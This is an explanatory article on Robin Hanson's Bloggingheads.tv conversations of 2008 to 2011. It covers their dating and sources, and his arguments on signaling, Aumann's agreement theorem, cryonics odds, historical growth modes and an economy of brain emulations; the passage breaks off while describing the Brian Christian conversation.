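# Robin Hanson's Bloggingheads.tv dialogues on signaling, brain emulations and the singularity

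## The dialogues and what survives of them

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. He argues that people hide many of their motives from themselves, and he forecasts an economy run by copies of human minds. Between July 2008 and October 2011, he recorded at least five video conversations for Bloggingheads.tv, a website that paired writers and academics over webcams. He spoke with the political writer Will Wilkinson, the economists Tyler Cowen and Karl Smith, the author Brian Christian and the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz. His conversations with Wilkinson and Cowen were mostly about social behavior and cryonics, the freezing of the newly dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. The 2011 conversations covered artificial intelligence and human enhancement.

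In the same years, Hanson was arguing with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly machine intelligence would arrive. Their main written debate took place in late 2008, after the Wilkinson conversation and before the other four, so only the Wilkinson conversation could have been preparation for it. They debated again in front of an audience in 2011.

### The site

The journalists Robert Wright and Mickey Kaus launched Bloggingheads.tv on 1 November 2005, and at first they were its only speakers. Two people in different places talked by webcam, and viewers saw them in a split screen. The site called these conversations "diavlogs", a blend of "dialogue" and "video blog". Links under the video let viewers skip to individual topics, each a few minutes long, and they could also download the audio alone.

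The production was homemade. After his first appearance, Hanson admitted in *BloggingHeads Hanson & Wilkinson* that he needed a better camera setup and a more reliable phone line. He also found an hour short and thought he could enjoy going on for a whole day. Viewers could see the listener as well as the speaker. One viewer, commenting on the economics blog Econlib (2009), enjoyed watching a participant pick up his cat and drink his coffee while his partner talked.

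By the time Hanson joined, the site had expanded beyond its founders. Bob Rosencrans, the founding chairman of the cable network C-SPAN, and a group of others invested in it in January 2007, and *The New York Times* began running selected segments among its opinion videos that October. More than a thousand people eventually took part. A newcomer often talked with a regular contributor who acted more or less as interviewer. Hanson's debut fits this pattern, since Wilkinson was a regular with his own segment, "Free Will".

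All three of Hanson's 2011 conversations were part of "Science Saturday", the site's weekly science slot. One or both of the science writers John Horgan and George Johnson usually appeared in it, but neither was Hanson's partner. In September 2009, four well-known science bloggers, among them the physicist Sean Carroll and the biologist PZ Myers, had refused to appear on the site again because they thought it gave creationists an unopposed platform. Science Saturday ended on 24 December 2011, eight weeks after Hanson's talk with Sarewitz. Wright announced the end of Bloggingheads in April 2022, but the website stayed online.

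### Hanson before the first dialogue

Hanson worked in computing before he turned to economics. Reason's contributor profile, *Robin Hanson*, lists him as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. A later grant proposal, published by Open Philanthropy, describes this period as nine years of writing AI software for a living. The biography in Singularity Weblog's *Robin Hanson* then lists a 1997 doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology, a health policy fellowship, the George Mason post and an affiliation with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center for research on humanity's long-term prospects. Hanson had therefore worked in both fields when he discussed the economics of AI with Smith in 2011, though his AI work had ended long before.

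Much of Hanson's early press was about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He lists his media coverage on a university web page, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, and counts 105 articles that mention him in connection with one project, the Policy Analysis Market, which critics called "terrorism futures".

Hanson's other ideas had also reached the public before July 2008. Six weeks before the Wilkinson conversation, the economist Russ Roberts interviewed him about signaling on the podcast EconTalk. Cowen, a colleague at George Mason, had described Hanson in a popular book, *Discover Your Inner Economist* (2007), as foreseeing a "robot economy" that would grow by more than 300 percent a year. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that Cowen had treated him like a character a novelist uses to air opinions too controversial to claim as their own.

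Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, was about the systematic mistakes people make and how they might correct them. It began as a group effort, and the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* entry describes Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main contributors before LessWrong, Yudkowsky's own forum, opened in 2009. So the two men were writing on the same site for largely the same readers at the time of the first dialogue and of the written debate later that year.

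The dialogues use some of that blog's vocabulary. Signaling is doing something difficult or expensive because it shows others a quality they cannot see directly, as when a student finishes a hard degree partly to prove diligence to employers. A whole brain emulation, which Hanson calls an "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, built from a scan so detailed that the model behaves as that person would. "Singularity" is easy to misread because Hanson means a jump to much faster economic growth, on the scale of the change from farming to industry, while Yudkowsky means the creation of intelligence greater than human.

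### Five conversations and their dates

Hanson's media list gives the titles and dates of four of the five conversations below. It does not include the conversation with Cowen, and the date for that one comes from blogs.

| Date | Partner | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2008 | Will Wilkinson | "Costly Truth-Seeking" |
| March 2009 (online by the 15th) | Tyler Cowen | No entry in Hanson's list |
| 4 March 2011 | Karl Smith | "The Economics of Artificial Intelligence" |
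| 24 March 2011 | Brian Christian | "Of All the Souls I Have Encountered" |
| 29 October 2011 | Daniel Sarewitz | "Human Enhancement" |

Other evidence agrees with the 2008 date. The economist Arnold Kling posted notes on the Wilkinson conversation at Econlib (2008), and Hanson replied to them there shortly before noon on 7 July.

Two of the 2011 dates look slightly wrong. Hanson lists both conversations under Science Saturday, but 4 March was a Friday and 24 March a Thursday. (The Sarewitz date is a Saturday.) Hanson may have noted the recording dates, or the site may have posted some episodes before the weekend. The dates could also be mistakes, since the list has others, such as the date of 1959 for an article about virtual humans from the news site Axios. An error of a day or two would not change the order of the conversations.

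The list is also easy to misread. Hanson sorts it by subject, so the Wilkinson conversation is under "Miscellaneous" and the three from 2011 are under "The Future", labeled Science Saturday with no mention of Bloggingheads. A reader searching for the site's name would find the Wilkinson conversation and then nothing for ten years. Hanson later recorded four more conversations, between 2016 and 2018. Two with James Hughes and one with Wright were for the sister site MeaningOfLife.tv, and one with Simon DeDeo, about government by prediction market, was for Bloggingheads.

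Hanson's conversation with Cowen took the longest to arrange. Readers at Econlib (2007) were proposing topics for a debate between the two economists in November 2007. Hanson asked his own readers for topics the following year, then fell ill on the scheduled day. Six months after asking, he reported on Overcoming Bias that the two were "finally on again for Tuesday". Kling linked to the video at Econlib (2009) on Sunday 15 March 2009, so if the plan held, they recorded it no later than Tuesday 10 March. The first commenter on Kling's post had been looking forward to it for over a year.

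The list omits Hanson's conversation with Cowen, even though Cowen was a close colleague and by 2009 a well-known blogger, and at least three economics blogs mentioned the conversation. The list could easily have missed a sixth conversation too, so the right count is "at least five."

### What the written record can support

No transcript of any of the five dialogues has surfaced, so anyone who wants the exact words would have to go to the videos. The writing that people did around them is easy to quote and compare, but its quality varies a good deal.

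The first sources are Hanson's own posts. In the one on Wilkinson, which is a few sentences long, he lists the subjects they discussed as overcoming bias, cryonics, social status, self-deception, disagreement "and more", but doesn't describe what either man argued. His post on Smith, *Econ of AI on BHTV* on Overcoming Bias, is far more useful because he restates one of his arguments from the conversation, an analogy between ways to make a nation rich and ways to build a mind. He also admits, having watched the video, that he probably talked too much. But Hanson chose what to include, and he left out almost all of Smith's side of the hour.

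The best record of the Cowen conversation is Cowen's 2009 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. It lists six topics with running times, beginning with twelve minutes on cryonics. The wording ("Tyler vs. Robin on the merits of cryonics") suggests that Cowen copied the list from the topic links under the video. The times add up to 48 minutes, but Cowen introduces the topics with "among others", so the conversation ran longer and covered more than the six topics listed.

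Kling's notes are the closest thing to minutes of the Wilkinson conversation. Judging by Hanson's response the next day, they are a fair guide to the subjects discussed but a poor guide to the wording. Kling reported Hanson as saying that people tend to disagree just to be contrary, and Hanson answered that people feel pressure both to conform and to diverge, to degrees that vary by setting. Hanson did not complain of being misquoted, and he agreed with Kling that the conversation had not covered any topic in much depth. Kling also mixes report with comment. For example, the explanation that people avoid cryonics for fear of looking weird is Kling's own, though it comes right after his summary of Hanson's case.

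On 8 July, in replies under the same notes, Hanson told two skeptics of cryonics that his hopes rested mainly on whole brain emulation. The replies are securely dated and in his own words, so they show what he believed that week. They aren't evidence that he said this to Wilkinson in the video, though a careless summary could easily imply that he did.

Viewers' comments are weaker evidence still, though a few help. One viewer asked why unbiased people would never knowingly disagree, a claim he recalled Hanson making "towards the beginning of the diavlog". He hedged his recollection ("something along the lines"), but he had just watched the video, wanted an answer, and had no obvious reason to invent the claim. Hanson pointed him to further reading and did not correct him. Most comments are less useful. The thread under Hanson's post soon turned into an argument about genes and aging. After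 the Cowen conversation, one of Kling's readers found Hanson more convincing but admitted having trouble following Cowen, and another wondered whether it was among the worst diavlogs ever, but neither recorded much of what the two men said.

Conversations with Tyler has a full transcript of a later conversation, *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)* (2018), which Cowen and Hanson recorded before an audience of graduate students on 6 February 2018. The transcript is good evidence for how Hanson explains signaling. But it cannot fill the gaps in the record of the Bloggingheads conversation, because it dates from nearly nine years later, after Hanson had co-written *The Elephant in the Brain*, a book on hidden motives.

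### Yudkowsky on the same site

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to work on the dangers of machines smarter than people. He holds that an AI able to improve its own design could very quickly become far more capable than the rest of the world. He also appeared on Bloggingheads, where he spoke with Horgan, Wilkinson, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson, among others.

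In the comments on the Overcoming Bias post about the Wilkinson conversation, one reader wished for "a head-to-head like this between Robin and Eliezer" on their disagreements about rationality. Another agreed, adding that even a chat would do. A third asked for a conversation between Hanson and Cowen, which appeared eight months later. Hanson's media list shows no Bloggingheads conversation with Yudkowsky, but it also omits the one with Cowen, so it is only weak evidence that Hanson and Yudkowsky never recorded one.

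Yudkowsky had a small part in planning the Cowen conversation. When Hanson first asked for topics, one suggestion on Overcoming Bias was "Why does Tyler expect a more normal future than you?" The question concerned a central difference between Hanson and most economists. Before the rescheduled recording, a reader raised it again, credited it to Yudkowsky, and thought the financial crisis had made it more relevant than ever. None of the six topics in Cowen's post matches it, but Cowen included the words "among others," so it may still have come up.

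## Signaling, disagreement and cryonics in the talks with Wilkinson and Cowen

Much of Hanson and Wilkinson's July 2008 discussion concerns the gap between the motives people profess and the motives they act on. According to Kling's notes at Econlib (2008), which add detail to Hanson's list of topics, the two men compared instinctive and conscious status-seeking and used the word "idealists" for people who believe that humans can rise above individual motives. Kling wondered whether someone who learns that a habit exists to raise his status should do it more, because he wants status, or less, because it does nobody else any good.

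Signaling appears in neither Hanson's list nor Kling's notes. But Hanson uses signaling theory to connect status to self-deception, and he had explained it at length on EconTalk six weeks earlier.

### Signaling

The textbook example of signaling is a credential. Suppose employers can't tell able workers from less able ones, and a worker with the credential earns 10 more than a worker without it. The effort of getting it is equivalent to losing 6 in wages for an able worker and 14 for a less able one. An able worker therefore gains 4 by getting the credential, while a less able worker would lose 4, so only able workers get it. Employers are then right to pay credential holders more, even if the course taught them nothing.

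The result depends on the difference in cost. If the less able could finish for 9, they would enroll too, and employers would have no reason to pay extra. The sorting is also expensive, since each able worker spends 6 to prove an ability they already had.

Hanson applies this reasoning beyond schools. In *Hanson on Signalling* (2008), the EconTalk interview, he argued that people buy too much medicine because they need to show friends and family that they care. He also discussed signaling in house sales, courtship and parenting. The logic is the same as for the credential, because a week at a bedside is a smaller sacrifice for someone who cares about the patient.

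He explained the mechanism ten years later in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018). He said the giver, the patient and the onlookers mostly don't know which treatments work, so the giver earns credit for pushing medicine whether or not it helps. He also thinks conversation is more plausibly a chance to show off one's "backpack of tools and skills" than the exchange of information people describe it as. When Cowen pressed him for a number, he attributed "well over 90 percent" of behavior in a rich society to signaling.

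Self-deception helps because a display of caring loses its value once it looks calculated. A hospital visitor who wants to look caring might give that motive away, but he has nothing to hide if he sincerely believes he came out of love. Some pretenses work even when they fool nobody. Hanson gives the example of a man drinking from a bottle in a paper bag. The police know what he is drinking, but the bag gives them an excuse not to arrest him.

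Hanson's 2018 remarks are also relevant to Kling's question about status. He accepts that most people may be happier not examining their motives. But he asks social scientists and policy analysts to examine such motives, because people who recommend reforms need to know what hospitals and schools are really for.

A common complaint about signaling theory is that it can explain anything. Cowen came close to making this complaint when he asked how introverts, who avoid company, could be signaling. Hanson answered that introverts show others they have little to hide, which makes them easier to trust. If both showing off and staying home count as signals, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the theory. When asked which voluntary behavior involves the least signaling, Hanson suggested scratching one's behind.

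Julia Galef, host of the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, raised a related objection. She suggested that patients might ignore information about the quality of their care simply by error, because people are bad with probabilities and would rather not think about risks. Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Error Is Not Simple* that error predicts that people will deviate from the best choice, but not in which direction. For example, people spend too much on medicine but too little on efficient light bulbs, and they ignore facts about hospitals but consume a lot of news they will never use. The error theory needs an extra assumption about which mistake people make in each case, and Hanson thinks these assumptions make it more complicated than his own theory.

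That is a good answer to Galef, but it doesn't settle the complaint about introverts. Hanson's account of medicine handles that complaint better because it makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. If people buy medicine to impress others, quality ratings that only the buyer sees should have little effect, while ratings that those others also see should have a large one. If buyers were simply ignorant about quality, there would be no reason to expect that difference.

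### Why honest people should not knowingly disagree

One viewer remembered Hanson telling Wilkinson that unbiased people would never knowingly disagree. The claim comes from a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976 about ideal reasoners, who revise their probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. The theorem needs two assumptions, which Cowen and Hanson spell out in a passage quoted at Econlib. The reasoners must have common priors, meaning that they would believe the same thing given the same information. Their opinions must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows his, and so on without end. They must then assign the same probability to any given claim.

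The proof considers two reasoners, Ann and Bob, and the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between them. Ann's private information divides this set into pieces. Her probability must be the same in every piece, or Bob could not be sure what it is, so it is also the probability for the whole set. The same is true of Bob's probability. Since both start from the same prior and consider the same set, their probabilities are equal.

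Kling gave viewers a simpler example. Suppose you estimate some quantity at 100 and I estimate it at 200. If we both think you know best, I should move to 100, and if we both think I do, you should move to 200. If we think our opinions are equally good, we should meet at 150.

This is a rule of thumb about trust, and the theorem doesn't require people to split the difference. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at even odds on a claim, then independent pieces of evidence take Ann to 80 percent and Bob to 60. Ann's odds are now 4 to 1 and Bob's are 3 to 2. If each learns the other's number and knows how the other reached it, they multiply the odds and agree on 6 to 1, or about 86 percent. This is higher than either of their earlier estimates because each has evidence the other lacked.

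Kling's answer did not satisfy the viewer. He wrote that asking who knows best helps only if both people agree on who that is, and they can disagree about that as honestly as about anything else. In the theorem's terms, he was denying that people have common priors. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson accept much of this as a description of how people disagree. They think random influences on belief, together with priors "that tell each person that he reasons better", can explain typical disagreement.

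Hanson argues that such priors are unreasonable because of where they come from. If a man trusts his own judgment over his neighbor's before seeing any evidence, that trust came from something such as his genes or upbringing, and the same kind of process gave his neighbor the opposite trust. Unless he has reason to think the process favored him, his confidence is an accident of birth. A contributor to Overcoming Bias included this idea in a summary of the debate, defining "sane" to exclude anyone whose priors are "too crazy to reflect on their own causal origins".

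This reply works best when two people have similar track records. It is weaker when one of them has evidence of being the better judge, but that person could then show the other the evidence.

The viewer also pointed out that believing truths and avoiding falsehoods are different goals, and that people may weigh them differently. That can explain why one person accepts a claim while another suspends judgment, but not why one gives it a probability of 90 percent and the other 20 percent. The theorem is about differences in probability like this one.

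Another objection, by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, appears in a post on Overcoming Bias. Some reasonable people reject the view that one should give every reasonable opinion equal weight. Anyone who holds the view must therefore give weight to its critics, and Weatherson argues that the result is incoherent. This is a serious problem for an unrestricted rule of deference, but it does not affect Aumann's theorem, since the theorem describes ideal reasoners and does not prescribe how anyone else should reason.

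Hanson had applied this reasoning in a talk that Kling described at Econlib (2007). He argued that people with a cause should work on their own biases before they work for the cause, because those who disagree with them are usually more right than they think. Cowen and Kling both rejected the argument. One of Kling's readers pointed out that reasonable people would then drop their causes to work on their biases, while unreasonable people would carry on.

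### What Hanson and Cowen argued about

Cowen was a difficult case for Hanson's theory of disagreement because the two still disagreed, even though they respected each other and Cowen had co-written the paper. Hanson had complained on Overcoming Bias that Cowen would announce a disagreement and then refuse to say what it was.

Cowen listed six topics for his March 2009 conversation with Hanson, and disagreement was not among them. After cryonics, they discussed whether fiction weakens people's grasp of reality (about seven minutes) and whether economists are evil (twelve). They then spent six minutes on how to value a person's life, eight on whether prediction markets would ever take off, and two on whether fame had made Cowen boring.

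The best account of an argument between the two comes from the viewer at Econlib who had trouble following Cowen. As he understood it, Cowen held that everyone relies on biased intuition at some level, so nobody can claim that his view is more rational just because of the method he used to reach it. Hanson distinguished intuition from reasoning by how far a person can put the steps into words. If the viewer got it roughly right, they disagreed about the value of explicit chains of reasoning, such as Hanson's case for cryonics.

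Cowen gave his side of two other topics in blog posts over the following days, though these may not match what he said on camera. In a Marginal Revolution post about a question of Hanson's, he agreed that people mostly become more conventional as they gain influence, saying that some sell out and others come to think well of a system that has rewarded them. He also defended his claim that people need not bet publicly on their opinions, suggesting that an offer to bet may signal a lack of confidence in the publicly available evidence.

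### Cryonics as a bet

Cryonics came up in both conversations. According to Kling's notes, Hanson told Wilkinson that cryonics has a positive expected return because the benefit is large and the chance of success is above zero. That argument needs figures for the odds and the price, since a lottery ticket also offers a large prize and some chance of winning.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Break Cryonics Down*, Hanson divided the success of cryonics into ten steps, all of which must go right. These include freezing that preserves the details a model of the brain would need, and brain science that produces workable models of the relevant cells. If each step has a 90 percent chance, the overall chance is about one in three. At 80 percent each, it is about one in ten. Lowering one of those steps from 80 to 50 percent leaves roughly 6 percent, which seemed about right to him.

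To estimate the value of revival, Hanson considered someone who earns $50,000 a year and values a year of life at twice that. With future years discounted at 2 percent, a very long life is worth $100,000 / 0.02, or $5 million. He halved this to $2.5 million because a person may only half identify with whoever wakes up. A 5 percent chance of revival is then worth $125,000, about the price of the most expensive cryonics plan at the time.

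The result depends heavily on when discounting starts and on the odds. Hanson starts discounting at revival, so the wait beforehand doesn't reduce the value. If revival took a century and the same 2 percent applied to the wait, the $125,000 would shrink to about $17,000. As for the odds, a reader on Overcoming Bias went through the same ten steps with much more pessimistic guesses and reported a total of about one in a billion. His figures actually multiply to about one in seven million, but even at those odds the chance is worth only 34 cents. *Will Cryonics Work?*, an essay in favor of cryonics, gives 85 percent or more, assuming good preservation and the arrival of the necessary technology. Much of the skepticism about cryonics concerns those two assumptions.

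Another reader set the probabilities aside and argued that, if Hanson was right about emulations, the future could add happy lives more cheaply by copying existing people than by reviving the frozen. On this view, someone who wanted to create years of life would do better to give the money for cryonics to global health or to preventing catastrophes. The objection has force against cryonics as charity, but less against a person who simply wants to go on living.

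The commenters under Kling's notes were more worried about damage to the brain. One explained that brain cells run short of fuel within minutes of losing oxygen. The pumps that keep their salts in balance fail, calcium floods in, and the cells start to break down. He thought 15 to 30 minutes without cooling would destroy much of the information in the brain's connections. Another said freezing bursts the cells, so a revived patient would wake with a blank mind. A defender of cryonics answered that technicians replace body fluids with a kind of antifreeze to prevent this, though he admitted that it is toxic and doesn't reach everywhere. The first commenter later conceded that the procedure might work if cooling began immediately after death.

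Hanson replied on 8 July 2008 that he mainly hoped for whole brain emulation, which "doesn't require rebooting existing biochemical processes". Emulation would avoid the problems of dead cells and toxic antifreeze, because a scanner needs only a readable structure, but it could not recover the information lost if the connections have dissolved. In the week of his first dialogue, Hanson's case for cryonics already depended on the technology behind his later economic forecasts.

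Emulation also raises the question of whether the copy would be the person who died. The economist Bryan Caplan, a friend and colleague of Hanson's, thought it obviously would not. Writing at Econlib in November 2009, he recalled asking whether Hanson would still be alive if someone made an upload of him and then shot his biological head off. Hanson answered, "I'd say that I just got smaller," and added that it depends on what you choose to define as you. Caplan asked why he didn't then identify with his Y chromosome or his writings and save the money. Hanson said there are limits to what a person can identify with.

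This dispute concerns one term in Hanson's calculation, the factor of one half for partial identification. Caplan's factor is zero, so no improvement in freezing or scanning can make the purchase worthwhile. Science can't settle the number either, as Caplan recognized. In a follow-up at Econlib, he argued that he and Hanson differed in their priors, not in their knowledge of science, and that Hanson's own work on disagreement should make him far less confident, given how many people find his position ridiculous.

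## Economic growth and brain emulations in the 2011 talks

Karl Smith had already joined Hanson's argument about machines and wages when they recorded their conversation in March 2011. Around the start of that year, Russ Roberts had interviewed Hanson on EconTalk for more than 90 minutes about a singularity brought on by robots, and Roberts and Hanson disagreed about whether cheap robots would lower human pay. Hanson asked other economists for their views in his blog post *Roberts On Robots*. Smith, who wrote for the blog Modeled Behavior, was one of the first to respond.

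### Copying a brain instead of designing a mind

Hanson told Smith that building a mind is like making a nation rich. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that a nation can trade with other nations in the usual way, develop good internal support for investment and innovation, or move all its people to a nation that is already rich. Someone building a mind can likewise keep writing code that does more things well, find a "super learning algorithm" that grows from scratch, or copy an existing human brain. Hanson favored copying "when possible".

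Engineers could copy a brain without a theory of intelligence, much as migrants can move to a rich country without knowing why it is rich. The country's laws and firms already work, so newcomers can earn more soon after arriving. Hanson had made this case for copying brains in June 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he proposed that researchers stop trying to understand the mind, at least for now. He doubted the other routes. The makers of Cyc, a database of common sense, had spent 23 years adding millions of facts, mostly by hand, and he thought it possible but unlikely that such a project would soon take off.

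In *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), the physicist Steve Hsu agreed with Hanson about the emulation route, because nature has already done so much to optimize the brain. But he warned that emulation might take much longer than 50 years. The analogy with migration can't settle the timing, because people can already migrate but nobody can yet scan a working mind. It explains why copying minds would be valuable, but not why the technology for it should be ready first.

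Hanson recorded one other argument about family size from the hour. Parents often say they have fewer children so they can help each one more. That can't be why some people have none, yet Hanson thought much the same factors decide whether people have any children and how many. He concluded that people are really choosing between more for themselves and more for their children. He then asked his readers for hard data, so his conclusion was still a hunch.

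### Growth modes

Hanson's notes on the conversation don't mention his history of economic growth, but his economic forecasts depend on it. He had set it out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised in 2000, and summarized it for IEEE Spectrum. He divides the human past into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. These are the magazine's figures:

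| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | No figure | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold | 10 |

The foraging figure is based on population growth. Over about two million years, the number of humans and their ancestors rose from around 10,000 to around 4 million, a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings.

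Hanson thinks most inventions don't change the growth rate because each improves only a small part of the economy. Computers get twice the power for the same money every couple of years, but someone writing a letter on one hardly notices. Very rarely, a faster way of growing appears in one part of the economy and keeps growing at that rate as it takes over the rest. Hanson suggests that such a change may need a minimum scale, so industry, for example, could not have started in a world as small or thinly settled as the foragers'.

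If an economy that doubles every 15 years, or about 5,480 days, grew 200 times faster, it would double every 27 days. It would then double about 13 times in a year and end the year some 10,000 times larger. A 60-fold speed-up would give a doubling time of three months, and a 250-fold speed-up would give three weeks.

Hanson's own range in the magazine was a week to a month, which doesn't follow from 15 years. In the 1998 paper, he estimated that industry is still speeding up toward a pace of 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives nine days and 38 days, which is close to his range.

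He also said that if the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first unusual growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

### Two jumps are very few

The obvious weakness is that the economic record contains only two jumps, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, and they don't show that a third is coming. Even if one is, and its size is a random draw from the same distribution as theirs, the chance that it falls between the two is only one in three. Hanson also counts an earlier jump, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population. Including it would raise the chance of landing inside the known range to one in two, but he concedes that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output.

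The forecast also depends on how one draws the curve. Hanson tried two formulas on the same 54 data points. One simply adds up four steadily growing terms. The other uses three terms and joins an old economy x to a new economy y by the rule

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where a large value of a gives a sudden switch and a value near zero gives a slow blend. The fitted values were 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry, so farming displaced foraging abruptly while industry grew up alongside farming.

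The two formulas fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, but they give very different forecasts. The four-term formula splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller steps and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years. The blending rule, which Hanson preferred, gives a range of only 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He called this "remarkably precise", but most of the precision comes from the choice of formula.

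Hanson tested both versions using only data up to 1900. The four-term version predicted a 35-fold increase in world output during the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold increase. His preferred version predicted only a 22-fold increase because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his timing estimates were less reliable than his growth-rate estimates. The timing has other problems. If industry lasts for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next growth mode is overdue. If it lasts for 16, as the growth of animal brains did, Hanson dates the next mode to about 2075, but six more doublings of 15 years each, starting in 2008, would end in 2098.

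Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, points out in *A note on historical economic growth* that modern growth could also be the result of continuous acceleration rather than separate modes. Hanson also tried a smoothly accelerating curve, which had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. That counts against the particular curve he tried, though a formula with four separate terms has more freedom to fit the data. The data are also thin. Open Philanthropy credits Hanson as the first to study economic output, and not just population, over so long a span, but the economist Brad De Long estimated the early output figures from population.

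Hanson's confidence varied between versions of the paper. In the May 2000 version, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change would probably come within a century. In another version of the abstract, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode. The weaker wording is better, because the history is a good reason not to dismiss very fast growth as absurd but a poor basis for forecasting a doubling time in weeks.

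### How an em economy would work

Past growth rates can't show what would cause another jump. Hanson looks for an innovation that affects nearly everything, which rules out most candidates. Even radical nanotechnology, he argued in IEEE Spectrum, would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, then less than a tenth of the US economy. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap artificial workers would matter far more.

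To make an em, engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record the location and type of every part of every neuron. They would also need models of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and would run these models together, connected as in the scan. Hanson guessed that the first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

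Copying would change the labor market because employers wouldn't have to wait for workers to grow up. They could train one em intensively and then copy it as often as they liked. Suppose a human lawyer charges $50 an hour, and an em that does the same work costs $1 an hour to build, house and power. Investors will keep making copies as long as clients pay more than $1. Every copy adds to the supply of legal work, so the price falls toward $1, and human lawyers can't charge more for the same work. When hardware costs half as much, the price falls toward 50 cents.

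At that point, an em earns just enough to cover its running costs, which Hanson lists as rent on a tiny body, spare parts, a few watts of power and a network connection. He thinks this holds whatever the ems' legal status, whether they are slaves, free workers in debt or illegal immigrants of a sort. He also expects investors to copy very few people, chosen for being productive in these conditions. If docile people turned out to be the most productive, the population might be mainly trillions of copies of a handful of them.

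Total output would meanwhile grow much faster. Factories can make workers more quickly than parents can raise them, and the cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A larger computer industry would also learn more quickly how to make cheaper computers.

Hanson worked out some of this in an earlier paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In its simplest model, the economy's steady growth rate is

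g = (t + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here t is the growth of general technology (1 percent a year), h is human population growth (1.5 percent) and p is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35 percent a year, halving them every two years). The weights α, β and γ measure how much labor, ordinary capital and computers contribute to output. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. These values give growth of 4.3 percent a year, which doubles the economy every 16 years.

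When machines can do all human work, labor's weight (α) falls to zero and the weight of computers (γ) becomes 0.27. As a result, growth rises to 45 percent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. Human population growth no longer matters, because the number of workers depends on the price of hardware.

This is a tenfold speed-up, far short of the 200-fold one. Hanson deliberately chose cautious numbers, and growth is faster if he assumes that technology improves with experience. Under that assumption, lowering labor's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth no longer settles at a steady rate. This sensitivity makes explosive growth conceivable, but the economic model gives little independent support for a doubling time of weeks.

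### Who would gain and who would lose

Roberts objected that an economist can't simply assume wages will fall, because machines raise the pay of people whose work complements theirs. He also doubted that large numbers of low-paid immigrants lower wages. In *Roberts On Robots*, Hanson replied that if trillions of immigrants were waiting offshore, willing to work for a dollar an hour, and a country let in as many as wanted to come, wages there would fall to a dollar an hour.

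Roberts is right about the machines economists have studied so far. Hanson gives the example of mass-produced cars, which raised the pay of machinists and designers while stable hands lost out. He pictures human jobs as land and machine ability as a rising sea. People on dry land gain because the machines' cheap output makes their own work more valuable. Ems are different, in his view, because they could do almost everything people do, so the sea would cover a wide plateau at once. The dispute therefore depends on how much work would remain exclusively human. Hanson allows for some, such as waiting on customers who insist on a human. If such work kept a weight of 0.05 in his formal model, the economy would double every 27 months, and human wages would rise along with it.

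Roberts also questioned whether an em is possible. He said that, as a religious person, he could imagine a brain involving something nobody can observe. Hanson replied that brains are made of the same familiar parts as everything else, so a good enough model of the parts must reproduce the behavior of the whole.

Hanson thinks that if wages collapse, people could still live well as owners, because land, buildings and machine businesses would gain value about as fast as the economy grew. Martin Ford, who writes about automation, examined this idea in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) as a possible answer to how people without wages could keep buying what the machines produced.

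A reply to Hanson at Econlib in May 2011, apparently by Bryan Caplan, described the same future cheerfully, with machines earning bare subsistence while humans lived off their "land, capital, and vast numbers of robots". One reader objected that most humans have no such property and are unlikely to get any. The objection is serious because growth alone wouldn't help these people. If wealth doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year, but someone who started with nothing would still have nothing. Hanson is probably right that a small part of the new wealth could support everyone, but it would have to be transferred to the people without property.

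Another reader complained that the reply had dropped Hanson's main assumption, since an emulation by definition has mental states like a human's. Much of the disagreement is about whether ems are people. If they are, the average person in Hanson's future is poor and works for subsistence, but if they are only tools, the same economy consists of rich humans with very cheap equipment. Caplan, who had already denied that a copy of Hanson would be Hanson, had little reason to count ems among the poor. The two were still arguing in 2016, when, according to an Econlib post, they debated the motion "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages."

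### The conversations with Christian and Sarewitz

Hanson next talked with Brian Christian about machines that imitate people without copying their brains. Christian had taken part in a Turing test, a contest in which judges chat by text and try to tell humans from programs, and had written a book about it, *The Most Human Human*. He concluded from the contest that people should try to live in ways that are hard for machines to mimic. According to *BHTV with Brian Christian*, Hanson's post about the 63-minute episode, Christian disliked customer service agents who follow scripts, and liked people who interrupt each other more than people who politely take turns.

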